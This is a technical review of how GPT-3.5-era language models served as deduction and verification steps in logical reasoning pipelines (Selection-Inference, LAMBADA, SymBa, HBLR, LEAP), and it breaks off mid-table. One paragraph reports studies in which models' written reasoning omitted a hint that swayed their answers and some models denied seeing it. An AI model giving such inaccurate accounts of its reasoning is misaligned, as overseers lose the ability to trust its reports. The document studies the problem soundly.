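# GPT-3.5-era language models as deduction and verification components in multi-step logical reasoning

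## What the pipelines were built to fix

Multi-step logical reasoning means getting from given statements to a conclusion through a series of smaller inferences. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups tried to make large language models better at this by building pipelines. A pipeline is a program that calls a model many times and gives it one narrow task per call, instead of asking for the whole argument at once. One call might select the statements relevant to the next step. Another draws a conclusion from them, which makes the model a deduction component. Another judges whether the conclusion holds, which makes the model a verification component, or checker. Many of these systems used GPT-3.5, the family of OpenAI models behind the early versions of ChatGPT.

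The usual method at the time was chain of thought, in which a model writes its reasoning in steps before its answer, all in one continuous output. Chain of thought raised scores on many tests, but those scores mostly counted final answers, which can be right by accident. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The problem is to find how much more likely Jerry is to roll a number greater than 3 on a six-sided die than to roll two even numbers in a row. Three of the six faces are greater than 3, so the first probability is 50%. The second is half of a half, or 25%, so the difference is 25%.

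gpt-3.5-turbo also answered 25%. It counted two faces greater than 3 instead of three, which gave 1/3, and three pairs of even rolls out of 36 instead of nine, which gave 1/12. It then subtracted 1/12 from 1/3 to get 1/4. Both probabilities were too low by 1/6, so the errors cancelled in the subtraction.

Anyone who checks only the final answer will mark this solution correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had already met this problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K. They trained a model to recognise good solutions, labelled the training examples by final answer alone, and noted that some solutions labelled correct had reached the answer through flawed reasoning. Ling and colleagues found correct answers with mistakes in the steps from every model they tried, including GPT-4.

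### Premises, steps and proofs

A premise is a statement that a reasoning step may rely on, either because the problem gives it or because an earlier step derived it. A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid step can have false premises, as in the dice problem, where the subtraction is valid but both numbers it starts from are wrong. A proof is a series of valid steps that begins with the given statements and ends with the statement in question, and its depth is the number of steps it needs. Ling and colleagues write the validity of a chain as V(S) = V(s₁) ∧ V(s₂) ∧ … ∧ V(sₘ), where ∧ means "and", so one invalid step makes the chain invalid even if the final answer is correct.

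There are two classic ways to look for a proof. Take three sentences, adapted from a test by Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*:

- Fae is a cat.
- Every cat is a carnivore.
- No carnivore is a herbivore.

The goal is to show that Fae is not a herbivore. Forward chaining starts from the known facts. Fae is a cat and every cat is a carnivore, so Fae is a carnivore. No carnivore is a herbivore, so Fae is not a herbivore. Backward chaining starts from the goal and looks for premises that would establish it. Since no carnivore is a herbivore, it is enough to show that Fae is a carnivore. Since every cat is a carnivore, it is enough to show that Fae is a cat. This is already known, so the search ends.

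Both searches find the same proof here, but they waste effort differently. Forward chaining derives everything that follows, whether or not the goal needs it. If we add "every carnivore is a mammal" and "every mammal is a vertebrate", it will also derive that Fae is a vertebrate. Backward chaining stays close to the goal but can spend steps trying to prove a condition that nothing in the problem satisfies. The system trained in *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) used only forward chaining. It added one new conclusion at a time until nothing more followed, then looked for the question among the results. That is practical only when the set of consequences is small. Later pipelines mixed the two methods. *Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares its deduction step to forward chaining and its goal-aware choice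 of premises to backward chaining.

### What GPT-3.5 was and how researchers could use it

The GPT-3.5 family included code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Researchers used these models through OpenAI's API, which let them send text to a model and get text back but not see its internals. They controlled the models mainly through the prompt, which typically held a few worked examples followed by the new problem. Saparov and He used eight examples, and Ling and colleagues mostly used one.

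Cost also mattered, since a pipeline may call the model dozens of times for a single problem. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced a price of $0.002 per thousand tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo, one-tenth the price of the existing GPT-3.5 models. A token is a word or part of one.

The chat interface that served the cheaper model, gpt-3.5-turbo, did not at first return token probabilities, and this restriction shaped several designs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a pipeline can use these probabilities to rank candidate premises, for instance. OpenAI's older completion interface returned some of them. Willison's *LLM 0.11* (2023) describes getting up to five alternatives for each token, with scores, from a completion model. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* listed log probabilities among the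 gaps still to close, and also announced that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would shut down on January 4, 2024. OpenAI's *Using logprobs*, dated December 20, 2023, shows the feature working in the chat interface. So for most of 2023, anyone building on gpt-3.5-turbo could use only its text. They could ask for a "yes" or "no" several times and take the most common reply, or they could use a different model for scoring.

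All this is now history. OpenAI's *Changelog* for November 2026 recommends the GPT-6.2 family to developers.

### How chains of thought went wrong

The pipelines targeted five kinds of failure. They overlap, and one bad solution can show several of them.

One problem was that models invented premises. *Selection-Inference*, by Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), separates the choice of premises from the deduction, using DeepMind's Gopher models. When they let the model write out its chosen facts freely, it often made some up, so they had it score the sentences already in the problem instead. The line between invented and legitimate premises is less clear in ordinary language than in logic. A problem about how many apples someone eats in November needs the premise that November has 30 days, which the problem may not state. A strict ban on outside premises would block that solution along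 with the bad ones.

Models also took invalid steps, such as miscounting the dice or reversing a rule. In a reversal, a model infers "every carnivore is a cat" from "every cat is a carnivore" and bases its later steps on that.

Irrelevant premises caused errors even when every statement was true. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) created variants of 100 fairly easy GSM8K problems by adding one irrelevant sentence to each. With chain-of-thought prompting, text-davinci-003 solved 80.0% of the original problems and 68.4% of the variants, and it solved every variant of only 9% of the problems. In one example, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months and wants a year's supply, which costs $48. The added sentence said that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. One prompting method included the ten months in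 the multiplication and produced an answer of $960.

The same experiments suggest that arithmetic was rarely the obstacle. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions per problem from code-davinci-002, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the problems. Taking the most common of the 20 answers (majority voting) raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%.

Irrelevant statements also distract models newer than GPT-3.5. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems with a controlled number of these distractors. On five-step problems, GPT-4.1 got every step right 26% of the time with one distractor and 2% of the time with fifteen. Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% to 19%. This measure is strict, since one wrong equation fails the whole solution, and final-answer accuracy held up better. The error rate grew roughly as a power of the number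 of distractors, with a larger exponent for longer problems. For Grok-3-Beta the exponent was 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five, so doubling the distractors raised the error rate by about 8% in the short problems and 40% in the long ones. This is a particular problem for chain of thought, because each conclusion the model writes down may be irrelevant to the next step and become another distractor.

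The pipelines were also meant to fix answers that did not depend on the reasoning written above them. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model sees the question throughout, so it can reach an answer without using the steps it has written. *Selection-Inference* aimed to prevent this by hiding the question from the component that draws the conclusion. The problem was still being studied in 2026, when *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reviewed experiments in which a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer but the written reasoning never mentioned it, and later ones in which models trained for long reasoning denied seeing any hint. Written steps do help a model reach an answer, even though they are less reliable as evidence of how it did so. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give GSM8K answers with no working, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

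Errors carry forward because later steps use earlier conclusions as premises. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a ten-step argument has about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes, and a twenty-step argument has about a 36% chance.

Independence is a rough assumption. Mistakes tend to cluster, because one wrong intermediate result can spoil later steps and some problems are harder than others. If we assume nothing about how errors cluster, ten steps that are each right 95% of the time could all be right anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time. A flawed chain can still reach the right number, as with the dice. But the formula explains why checking every step is appealing. Suppose a checker approves every good step and catches four out of five bad ones, and the pipeline retries whatever the checker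 rejects. The error rate per accepted step falls from 5% to about 1%, and the ten-step figure rises from 60% to about 90%. The gain depends on how often the checker approves wrong reasoning, which is called false acceptance.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He built a dataset called PrOntoQA to measure how often these models took bad steps. A program generates a small hierarchy of categories, picks a proof that runs up through it, turns both into simple English, and adds distractor sentences to make the answer hard to guess. The problems look like the one about Fae. Because the sentences follow a fixed grammar, another program can translate the model's chain of thought back into logic and classify every step by whether it is valid, whether it skips anything, and whether it leads towards the goal.

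The experiments varied the length of the proof (one, three or five steps) and whether the sentences appeared in the order the proof needs them or in reverse. They also varied the content. Some problems used real categories with true statements, some used real categories with mostly false statements ("all mammals are cats"), and others used fictional categories, such as "wumpus", about which a model has no prior information. Each of the 48 experiments used 400 problems, and the main runs took place in September 2022.

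Only the largest model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. It handled one-step and three-step proofs well, but its accuracy fell to chance on five-step proofs with the sentences in reverse order. When the statements were true and about real categories, however, it did about as well at five steps as at three, apparently because it could skip steps using what it already knew. A test built on familiar facts would therefore have overstated the model's reasoning ability.

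More surprisingly, 93.2% of the model's steps in the five-step fictional problems were valid by the one rule the proofs required, and 5.9% were invalid. When a proof failed, the first departure from the correct path was usually a valid but unhelpful step. For example, a model asked to prove that Fae is not a herbivore would get as far as "Fae is a carnivore", then apply the rule that carnivores are mammals and write "Fae is a mammal", which is true but doesn't help the proof. The model sometimes returned to the correct path, but the longer it stayed off, the less likely it was to return. Neither majority voting nor prompts with worked examples of a search that backs out of dead ends changed this pattern.

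A checker that tests only validity will approve "Fae is a mammal", which is a valid step, so a pipeline needs something else to choose the premises, look ahead, or try several branches. Invalid steps still need attention, since a rate of 6% per step adds up over a long proof, but on this evidence GPT-3.5-era models were better at drawing single conclusions than at deciding which ones to draw. The evidence is narrow, because every problem used a single rule of deduction, no proof went beyond five steps, and the sentences were very plain. Saparov and He expected planning to matter more in mathematics, where each point in a proof has many more possible next steps.

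### The datasets that recur

PrOntoQA is one of five datasets used repeatedly in this line of work. GSM8K, the source of the dice problem, has about 8,500 word problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve, and the answer is a single number.

The ProofWriter dataset, which shares its name with the system by Tafjord and colleagues, contains facts and rules in template English, such as "If someone is blue then they are kind". It also includes questions that need up to five reasoning steps, along with a full set of proofs. One version treats anything that cannot be proved as false, while the other labels a statement "Unknown" if it can be neither proved nor disproved.

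FOLIO is harder to solve by matching patterns, because people with training in logic wrote it. *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,430 conclusions over 487 sets of premises, and pairs each sentence with a version in first-order logic, a formal language with objects, properties, relations and the quantifiers "all" and "some". A program checked that the labels followed from the formulas. One problem lists six types of wild turkey and rules out five of them for Tom, a wild turkey, so the reader must find his type by elimination. *FOL2NS* (2026) takes its training sentences from FOLIO.

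*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of 1,840 reasoning trees for school science exam questions. Trained annotators wrote the trees, which average 3.2 steps and lead from simple facts to the answer. One version of the task adds 15 to 20 distractor sentences. A step counts as good if a person would typically infer its conclusion, which is a looser standard than logical validity. For example, one tree goes from "an animal's shell is usually hard" and "something hard can be used for protection" to the claim that the shell is hard for protection. Most readers would accept that step, although it isn't strictly valid.

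## Selection-Inference: separating the choice of premises from the deduction

Selection-Inference became the template for the GPT-3.5 pipelines, which also use one model call to choose premises and another to draw a conclusion from them. Creswell and colleagues at DeepMind released it in May 2022 and ran it on the company's Gopher models, not GPT-3.5. LEAP, a planning system by Zhao and colleagues, has the same two components and comes in a GPT-3.5 version.

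Before building Selection-Inference, Creswell and colleagues measured where language models failed at logic. They tested Gopher models of several sizes on 50 logical reasoning tasks (46 in the version published in 2023), with five worked examples in each prompt. The largest, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance on the 38 multiple-choice logic tasks. Larger models beat smaller ones, but size helped much less with logic than with other language tasks. The models did well when a question needed one simple inference from the relevant facts. Their scores fell when the prompt also included irrelevant facts, when they had to recall the facts from memory, and when the problem needed more steps. Selection-Inference therefore uses the model for only one step at a time and removes the irrelevant facts before each inference.

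### How the loop works

The program starts with a context C⁰, which is the set of given statements, and a question q. On each turn t it does three things:

- It selects a few statements sᵗ from the context Cᵗ, with the question in view.
- It asks the model for a new fact fᵗ that follows from sᵗ alone.
- It adds the new fact to the context, so that Cᵗ⁺¹ = Cᵗ ∪ {fᵗ}.

Creswell and colleagues give an example from bAbI, a collection of toy question-answering tasks. The context describes several animals and includes the statements "greg is a lion", "brian is a lion" and "brian is white". The question is what colour Greg is.

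The selection prompt contains the worked examples, then the context and the question. The program scores each statement in the context by the model's probability for it as the next sentence, and adds the most probable one to the prompt. It then scores the statements again to select a second. On the first turn, it selects "brian is a lion" and "brian is white". The program passes them to the inference prompt, followed by the word "Therefore", and the model completes the line with "lions are white". On the second turn, the program selects this new rule together with "greg is a lion", and the model concludes that Greg is white. The program takes the last inference as the answer.

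The first inference is not strictly valid, because one white lion does not imply that all lions are white. This step is expected here because this bAbI task tests induction (generalisation from examples). In a deduction problem it would be a mistake, and nothing in the loop would catch it.

### Limiting what each call receives

Scoring the given statements prevents invented premises, because the program can choose only among sentences already in the context.

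Hiding the question from the inference call stops the model from bypassing its own steps. The selection call receives the question but can only copy sentences, and the inference call then writes new sentences using only those copied. The question can therefore influence the answer only through the choice of premises. This is why Creswell and colleagues describe the trace as causal, meaning that the answer depends on the steps written above it.

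A causal trace can still be wrong. If the inference call produces a false statement, the program adds it to the context, and later turns can select it like any given fact. So the ban on invented premises fully protects the first turn, but protects later turns only as far as the earlier inferences are sound. During inference, the model can also rely on what it learned in training, such as what lions usually look like. Human evaluators checking traces on bAbI tasks judged 60% of the selections valid and 56% of the inferences correct, compared with 47% and 38% for chain of thought.

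Scoring also requires token probabilities, which gpt-3.5-turbo did not return for most of 2023. Creswell and colleagues had a second method that needs only the model's text output. In this version, which requires extra training, the model writes only the labels of the sentences it selects, such as "sent 4", and the program inserts the sentences themselves.

### What the split gained

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model on ten tasks, five from bAbI and five from ProofWriter. The model averaged 58.75% with Selection-Inference, compared with 41.32% with chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. The 280-billion-parameter model scored 44.03% with chain of thought and 33.84% when it answered directly.

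The 2.94% makes the gain look bigger than it was. An answer counted only if it matched the expected wording, and a small model with no worked reasoning to imitate often misses the format. The same model scored 59.21% when it could choose from a list of answers, although chance is also much higher there. Chain of thought is the better comparison because its prompts contained the same worked reasoning as those for Selection-Inference. Selection-Inference's lead of 17 percentage points over it therefore comes from splitting up the steps.

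Selection-Inference's lead was clearest on bAbI's deduction task, where it was the only model to solve every problem, and on ProofWriter problems of depth 0 and 1, where Creswell and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage over all the other models.

Further training on single steps raised the ProofWriter average from 57.93% to 78.95%. Selection was harder to learn than inference. The inference model passed 99% accuracy after 300 training updates, while the selection model trained for 40,000 updates and still did noticeably worse on problems that needed more steps. Choosing the first premises of a long proof takes planning, since the benefit appears only several steps later. Saparov and He reached a similar conclusion about text-davinci-002 a few months afterwards.

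Selection-Inference had no way to decide when to stop or to check an inference before adding it to the context. The loop ran for a fixed number of turns, which Creswell and colleagues set for ProofWriter to the known depth of the problem. Someone with a new problem would not know that depth. The researchers listed both missing parts as future work, along with searching over alternative traces.

### A stopping rule and a search

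Three months later, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) added the stopping rule and the search in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, and trained a separate copy for each job. They also defined two properties that the system's reasoning traces should have. A trace is connected if every selected statement comes from the original context or an earlier inference. It is valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from the statements selected for it. Selecting statements by sentence label makes the traces connected by design.

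The stopping component, or halter, runs after each inference. It gets the question and the latest inference, and another trained model answers "yes" or "no" to whether these are enough. If yes, the model receives the inference and the answer choices, without the question, and picks the closest match. If the system reaches its limit on turns without a yes, it returns "Unknown". (The ProofWriter version does this in one step.)

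The search scores each partial trace with a "value function", a model trained to label the latest step "correct" or "incorrect". The score is the probability the model assigns to "correct". The program generates several candidate steps, keeps the few highest-scoring ones, extends each of those in several ways, and repeats until all the surviving traces have halted.

The value function is trained to treat a step as correct only if it is valid and lies on the shortest path to the answer, so a true but useless conclusion counts as incorrect. Its negative training examples came from replacing one of the right premises with a random one and letting the inference model draw a conclusion. It therefore learned mostly to recognise bad selections, and had much less chance to learn to recognise bad inferences from good premises.

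Search helped most on the longest proofs. On ProofWriter, it raised accuracy from 98.3% to 99.4% at depth 1 and from 38.4% to 63.4% at depth 5. A value function trained on EntailmentBank's science questions did almost as well at depth 5, with 61.7%, so what it had learned transferred between datasets. In most of the remaining failures, the system answered "Unknown". When Creswell and Shanahan excluded those problems, ProofWriter accuracy was close to perfect at every depth.

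Another test checked whether the answers depended on the context by removing the facts from ProofWriter and leaving only the rules, which makes a proper proof impossible. A comparison model that wrote a whole proof and then an answer still got 61.2% right, about 4 points less than with the facts. The accuracy of Selection-Inference with the halter dropped by 49 points, to 29.5%, mostly because it returned "Unknown". Answer accuracy alone would also have been misleading on the version of EntailmentBank with distractors. A model that wrote its whole proof in one go, with the same halter and search, scored 76.2% against 72.9% for Selection-Inference, but it used made-up facts in 40% of the problems, while Selection-Inference did so in none.

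Creswell and Shanahan say that they cannot guarantee each inference. If the selection model picks two unrelated statements, the inference model may draw a nonsensical conclusion, and the value function may fail to reject it.

### LAMBADA: starting from the goal

Both DeepMind systems chain forward. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) argued in *LAMBADA* that this makes selection needlessly hard. For instance, to show that Anne is white, a forward system may have to pick out "Anne is cold", "Anne is round" and "cold, round people are white" from a dozen statements. Selection-Inference picks them one at a time and cannot undo a bad first pick. Each inference also adds a statement to the pool, so a system that starts with n statements chooses from n + k − 1 on turn k.

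LAMBADA, which ran on Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, uses backward chaining, which means it reasons from the goal back to the facts. An ordinary program controls the search and calls the language model for four narrow tasks. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is "Eric is nice" and the facts are that Eric is young, big and cold.

1. Fact Check looks for a given fact that proves or disproves the goal. Here there is none.
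2. Rule Selection looks for rules whose conclusion matches the goal, and finds that big, red, young people are nice.
3. Goal Decomposition turns the rule's conditions into new goals: Eric is big, Eric is red, Eric is young.
4. Sign Agreement compares the rule with the goal once the program has proved those conditions. If the rule had ended in "not nice", proving its conditions would have disproved the goal.

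According to the facts, Eric is big and young, so the program only has to prove that he is red, which it does by the same procedure. Big, rough, cold people are red, so it must show that Eric is rough. He would be rough under one rule if he were round, but nothing supports that. Under another rule, people who are cold and young are rough, and Eric is both, which completes the proof.

The program tries shorter rules first, stores results so that it doesn't prove anything twice, and stops searching a branch at a maximum depth. If every branch fails, it returns "unknown", so it doesn't need a trained halter.

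Kazemi and colleagues ran all three methods on PaLM, using 1,000 ProofWriter problems at each level, each with the answer "proved", "disproved" or "unknown". The last two columns of the table give the average number of model calls per problem.

| Maximum depth | Chain of thought | Selection-Inference | LAMBADA | Calls, Selection-Inference | Calls, LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 97% | 98% | 28 | 3 |
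| 1 | 59% | 61% | 90% | 27 | 7 |
| 2 | 58% | 56% | 87% | 57 | 10 |
| 3 | 54% | 51% | 82% | 99 | 13 |
| 5 | 50% | 46% | 72% | 219 | 19 |

Much of the computation in Selection-Inference probably goes to scoring. With 20 statements in the context and two picks per turn, five turns would take about 220 scorings.

Selection-Inference's errors fit the argument about a growing pool. Kazemi and colleagues examined five-step PrOntoQA problems where Selection-Inference had missed an existing proof. The first inference was on the correct path in 53% of these cases, and the fifth in only 31%. Selection-Inference also repeated inferences. On five-step ProofWriter problems that it wrongly labelled "unknown", all five inferences were different in only 29% of cases, and in 7% it drew the same conclusion five times.

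Chain of thought also often reached the correct label through an incorrect proof. It scored quite well even at depth 5 in a version of ProofWriter without the "unknown" label, so the researchers read 50 of its proofs that had led to a correct label. Only 28% of the proofs were correct, compared with 94% for LAMBADA. The dataset contains patterns that give answers away, such as that goals containing "not" are mostly false, and a model that handles the whole problem at once can exploit them. LAMBADA's modules have little chance to do so, because none of them goes directly from the whole problem to the final label. Chain of thought produced worse proofs when the researchers wrote its worked examples backward, so backward reasoning alone does not explain LAMBADA's advantage.

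I read the comparison as strong evidence against the basic forward loop but weaker evidence against forward chaining in general, because it did not include the version with a halter and a search. LAMBADA is also limited to classifying a given statement, so it cannot answer "What colour is Greg?", and it still needs many more model calls than chain of thought.

### SymBa: the parts that LAMBADA leaves out

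*SymBa* (Lee and Hwang, 2024) argues that LAMBADA implements backward chaining incompletely. It compares LAMBADA with SLD resolution, a standard logic programming algorithm from 1974, and finds two omissions.

The more serious problem concerns variables. Suppose Alan is young, Bob is young and round, and a rule states that if someone is young and round, Charlie is cold. The "someone" has to be the same person in both conditions. SLD resolution tries Alan first, carries his name to the second condition, finds no evidence that Alan is round, and goes back to try Bob. LAMBADA checks separately whether someone is young and whether someone is round, so it can accept Alan for the first and Bob for the second, and conclude that Charlie is cold. The conclusion is true here, but the proof is wrong. Without the fact that Bob is young, the same reasoning would still conclude that Charlie is cold, even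 though that would no longer follow.

LAMBADA also does not support "or". Disproving "young and round" only requires disproving either half, but LAMBADA has no procedure for this, which causes problems with negation.

SymBa gives control of the proof to a symbolic solver, a program that applies SLD resolution to formal statements. The solver starts with an empty database, so it fails at once. Each time it cannot prove a goal, it calls the language model, which searches the problem text for a fact or rule that might help and translates it into a formal statement. The program checks that the statement is well formed and matches the goal, adds it to the database, and tries again. The language model only finds and translates premises, while the solver does all the deduction, so the proof is sound as long as the translations are accurate.

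Lee and Hwang tested SymBa and LAMBADA on newer models, including GPT-4 Turbo. On stories about family relations, where the same relative often has to appear in two conditions, they checked 30 proofs per system that had led to correct answers. All of SymBa's proofs were correct, compared with 13% of LAMBADA's. On GSM8K, SymBa scored 63.8%, while LAMBADA scored zero because it cannot pass a calculated number back to the original question.

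Results on ProofWriter were more mixed. SymBa scored higher overall (79.8% against 69.7% for LAMBADA) and much higher on proofs that involve negation (72.2% against 4.7%). The 4.7% may be too low, since the scores for the separate groups imply an overall score for LAMBADA of about 62% rather than the reported 69.7%. LAMBADA did better on proofs without negation, with 73.2% against 59.6%. SymBa was also much cheaper and faster, running 300 problems for $27 in a little over an hour, compared with $222 and 24 hours for LAMBADA.

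### HBLR: backward reasoning without a solver

A solver can only use what the model has translated, and ordinary sentences do not always translate cleanly. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called HBLR that translates only part of the problem. A filter picks out sentences with a clear logical structure, the model translates them into first-order logic, and a second prompt checks whether each translation keeps the meaning. Doubtful sentences stay in English. In one example, the system translates a rule about when to take an umbrella but leaves "Based on the weather forecast, it might rain" in English.

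The language model then assumes that the conclusion is true and works backward through the premises that would have to support it, reviewing and revising its steps. Assuming the conclusion is a good way to find relevant premises, but it does not prove the conclusion, because a statement can be compatible with the premises without following from them. HBLR relies on the language model to judge whether the conclusion follows or is merely compatible.

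Li and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect of reasoning direction better than the earlier ones, because they replaced backward reasoning with forward chain of thought and kept the step checking the same. With GPT-4, the backward version was more accurate on all five datasets, by 5.7 points on average and by 8.2 points on ProofWriter.

With gpt-3.5-turbo, HBLR scored 63.24% on ProofWriter, compared with 49.17% for chain of thought. On a set of ordering puzzles, it scored 49.77%, while a system that handed the deduction to a solver scored 69.06%. GPT-3.5-turbo could translate these puzzles reasonably well but often failed to reason through them. With DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model from 2025, HBLR scored 99.61% on the same puzzles and the solver-based system 99.50%.

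*Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) describes training a model to decide for each problem whether to reason backward, which improved its accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks and shortened its answers.

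## LEAP: GPT-3.5 deduces while a smaller model scores the proof

Unlike Selection-Inference, LEAP considers where premises would lead when choosing them and tests whether an argument has reached its goal. Zhao and colleagues presented it at the language-processing conference EMNLP in December 2023. In the GPT-3.5 version, gpt-3.5-turbo selects premises and draws conclusions, while a smaller model, DeBERTa, estimates whether any of those conclusions establishes the goal. A second version, used in most of the detailed experiments, replaces gpt-3.5-turbo with two T5 models of 60 million parameters each.

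### The proof score

DeBERTa serves as an entailment model. Given two sentences, it estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. LEAP compares every derived statement with the goal in this way and keeps the highest result, the proof score:

f(T, x₀) = maxₙ p_ver(x₀ | xₙ)

Here x₀ is the goal, T is the set of given and derived statements, and p_ver(x₀ | xₙ) is DeBERTa's probability that statement xₙ entails the goal.

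Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an EntailmentBank problem about eagles, which has four premises. The first step selects "eagles eat rabbits" and "rabbits are animals" and derives "eagles eat animals". The second combines this with another premise to derive "eagles only eat animals". The third derives "eagles are carnivores", which means the same as the goal. DeBERTa should score this conclusion higher than "eagles only eat animals", which is an intermediate step.

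The proof score ignores the premises behind each conclusion. If the deduction component generated "eagles are carnivores" from two sentences about rabbits, the score would be just as high as if the premises supported it. DeBERTa therefore checks whether the proof reaches its goal, and the validity of the steps depends entirely on the deduction component.

Formal logic would have closed this gap, and Zhao and colleagues tried it on EntailmentBank. They used a trained T5 model to translate the sentences into first-order logic and passed the result to a logic engine, but most of the translations were too poor to use. For example, "Driving is a kind of skill" became a malformed formula about a vehicle.

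### Looking ahead before each choice

Without planning, LEAP searches much as Creswell and Shanahan's system did. It extends each partial proof in B ways and keeps the B most probable results, first for selections and then for deductions. When it reaches the step limit, it returns the proof with the highest proof score. The weakness is that a selection can look probable at the current step but not help complete the proof.

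Planning changes how the program ranks the candidates:

1. The selection component proposes several pairs of premises.
2. For each pair, the program draws a conclusion and continues the argument for D more steps, always taking the single best option. This imagined continuation is a roll-out.
3. DeBERTa compares each conclusion in the roll-out with the goal, and the best match determines the pair's bonus.
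4. The program keeps the pairs with the best totals and throws the imagined steps away.

The score of a selection s becomes u = log p_sel(s) + αΔu, where log p_sel(s) is the selection component's log-probability for s and α is a weight. The bonus is Δu = max_d log p_ver(x₀ | ỹ_d), where ỹ_d is the conclusion at step d of the roll-out. Candidate deductions get a score v in the same way. In the eagles problem, a pair of premises that yields "eagles only eat animals" would get credit for "eagles are carnivores", which comes one step later.

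In the GPT-3.5 version, Zhao and colleagues set the first term, made up of the selection and deduction scores, to zero because gpt-3.5-turbo did not return probabilities at the time. They ranked the candidates by the look-ahead bonus alone. gpt-3.5-turbo still determined which candidates were on the list, but their ranking depended entirely on DeBERTa's scores, so nothing offset any systematic error in those scores.

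Without planning, each step takes 3B operations, because each of the B partial proofs needs a selection, a deduction and a verification. Planning by looking ahead adds 3B²D operations for selections and another 3B²D for deductions, making the total 1 + 2BD times as large. With B = 5 and D = 2, each step takes 315 operations instead of 15, or 21 times as many. The small version slowed down by only 11 times, from 2.8 to 31 seconds per problem, because much of the work ran in parallel. With GPT-3.5, the selections and deductions inside the roll-outs are also calls to a paid API. Zhao and colleagues suggest training a model to predict what a roll-out would find instead of running it.

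### How search exploits the checker

Zhao and colleagues tested the small version on EntailmentBank with both provable and unprovable goals. They took each unprovable goal from another problem, choosing the one that a trained T5 model rated most plausible for the given premises. The system accepts a goal if its proof score reaches a threshold. Accuracy depends on this threshold, so the first two columns below give the area under the curve of accuracy against threshold. The last column gives the probability that a random provable goal outscores a random unprovable one, where 0.5 is chance.

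| Small version of LEAP | Provable goals | Unprovable goals | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Planning | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Planning with retrained DeBERTa | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Planning made the system far better at recognising provable goals but much worse at rejecting unprovable ones. If the threshold runs evenly from 0 to 1, the area for provable goals equals their average proof score, and the area for unprovable goals equals one minus theirs. In that case, planning roughly doubled both average scores, from 0.42 to 0.86 for provable goals and from 0.22 to 0.46 for unprovable ones. The system still became much better at ranking provable goals above unprovable ones, so the search was finding real proofs, but it was also finding invalid ones that scored well.

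This happens because the program looks for whatever DeBERTa scores highly. A correct proof can get a high score, but when the goal isn't provable, any high score is a mistake, such as one given to a statement that shares many words with the goal without implying it. A wider search finds more of these mistakes. If an entailment model wrongly gives a high score to 2% of irrelevant statements, and its mistakes are independent, a search that tries 100 such statements has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of accepting at least one.

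A pilot experiment with different values of B fits this account. Keeping more partial proofs slightly raised accuracy on provable goals and slightly lowered it on unprovable ones, but the ranking barely changed.

### Retraining the checker on its own mistakes

Zhao and colleagues used the same search to find DeBERTa's mistakes and train them away. For each training problem, they took a goal x̄₀ that the premises could not prove, ran the planning search on it anyway, and picked a deduction ȳ from the path it found. They paired this with a provable goal x₀ and a deduction y from its correct proof. Training then minimised

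ℓ = log p_ver(x̄₀ | ȳ) − log(p_ver(x̄₀ | ȳ) + p_ver(x₀ | y)).

This is the logarithm of the bad pair's share of the two scores. If both pairs score 0.9, the share is 50%. If the bad pair's score falls to 0.1 while the good pair's stays at 0.9, the share is 10%.

Only the ratio of the scores matters here, so scores of 0.01 and 0.09 would satisfy the loss equally well, even though a verifier that gave correct deductions a score of 0.09 would be useless. A second term, the regulariser, prevents this:

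Ω = −p⁻ log p − (1 − p⁻) log(1 − p)

Here p⁻ is the original DeBERTa's score for the correct pair and p is the new score. The term is smallest when the two are equal, so it penalises any change from the original score on correct deductions.

With both terms, the figure for unprovable goals rose from 0.54 to 0.82, and the figure for provable goals held at 0.87. Without the regulariser, the ranking figure was 0.79, worse than planning with the original DeBERTa. Retraining without the regulariser also damaged the model's general ability to judge entailment. Its accuracy on MNLI, the standard dataset on which it had learned the task, fell from 91.7% to 62.0%, compared with 91.4% when the regulariser was used.

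### What GPT-3.5 gained on PrOntoQA

Zhao and colleagues tested the GPT-3.5 version of LEAP on PrOntoQA problems about fictional categories, 100 at each depth. They compared it with chain of thought and with their own run of Selection-Inference on GPT-3.5. The answers are true or false, so guessing should score about 0.5. The figure after each ± is the approximate margin of a 95% confidence interval.

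| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.66 ± 0.09 |
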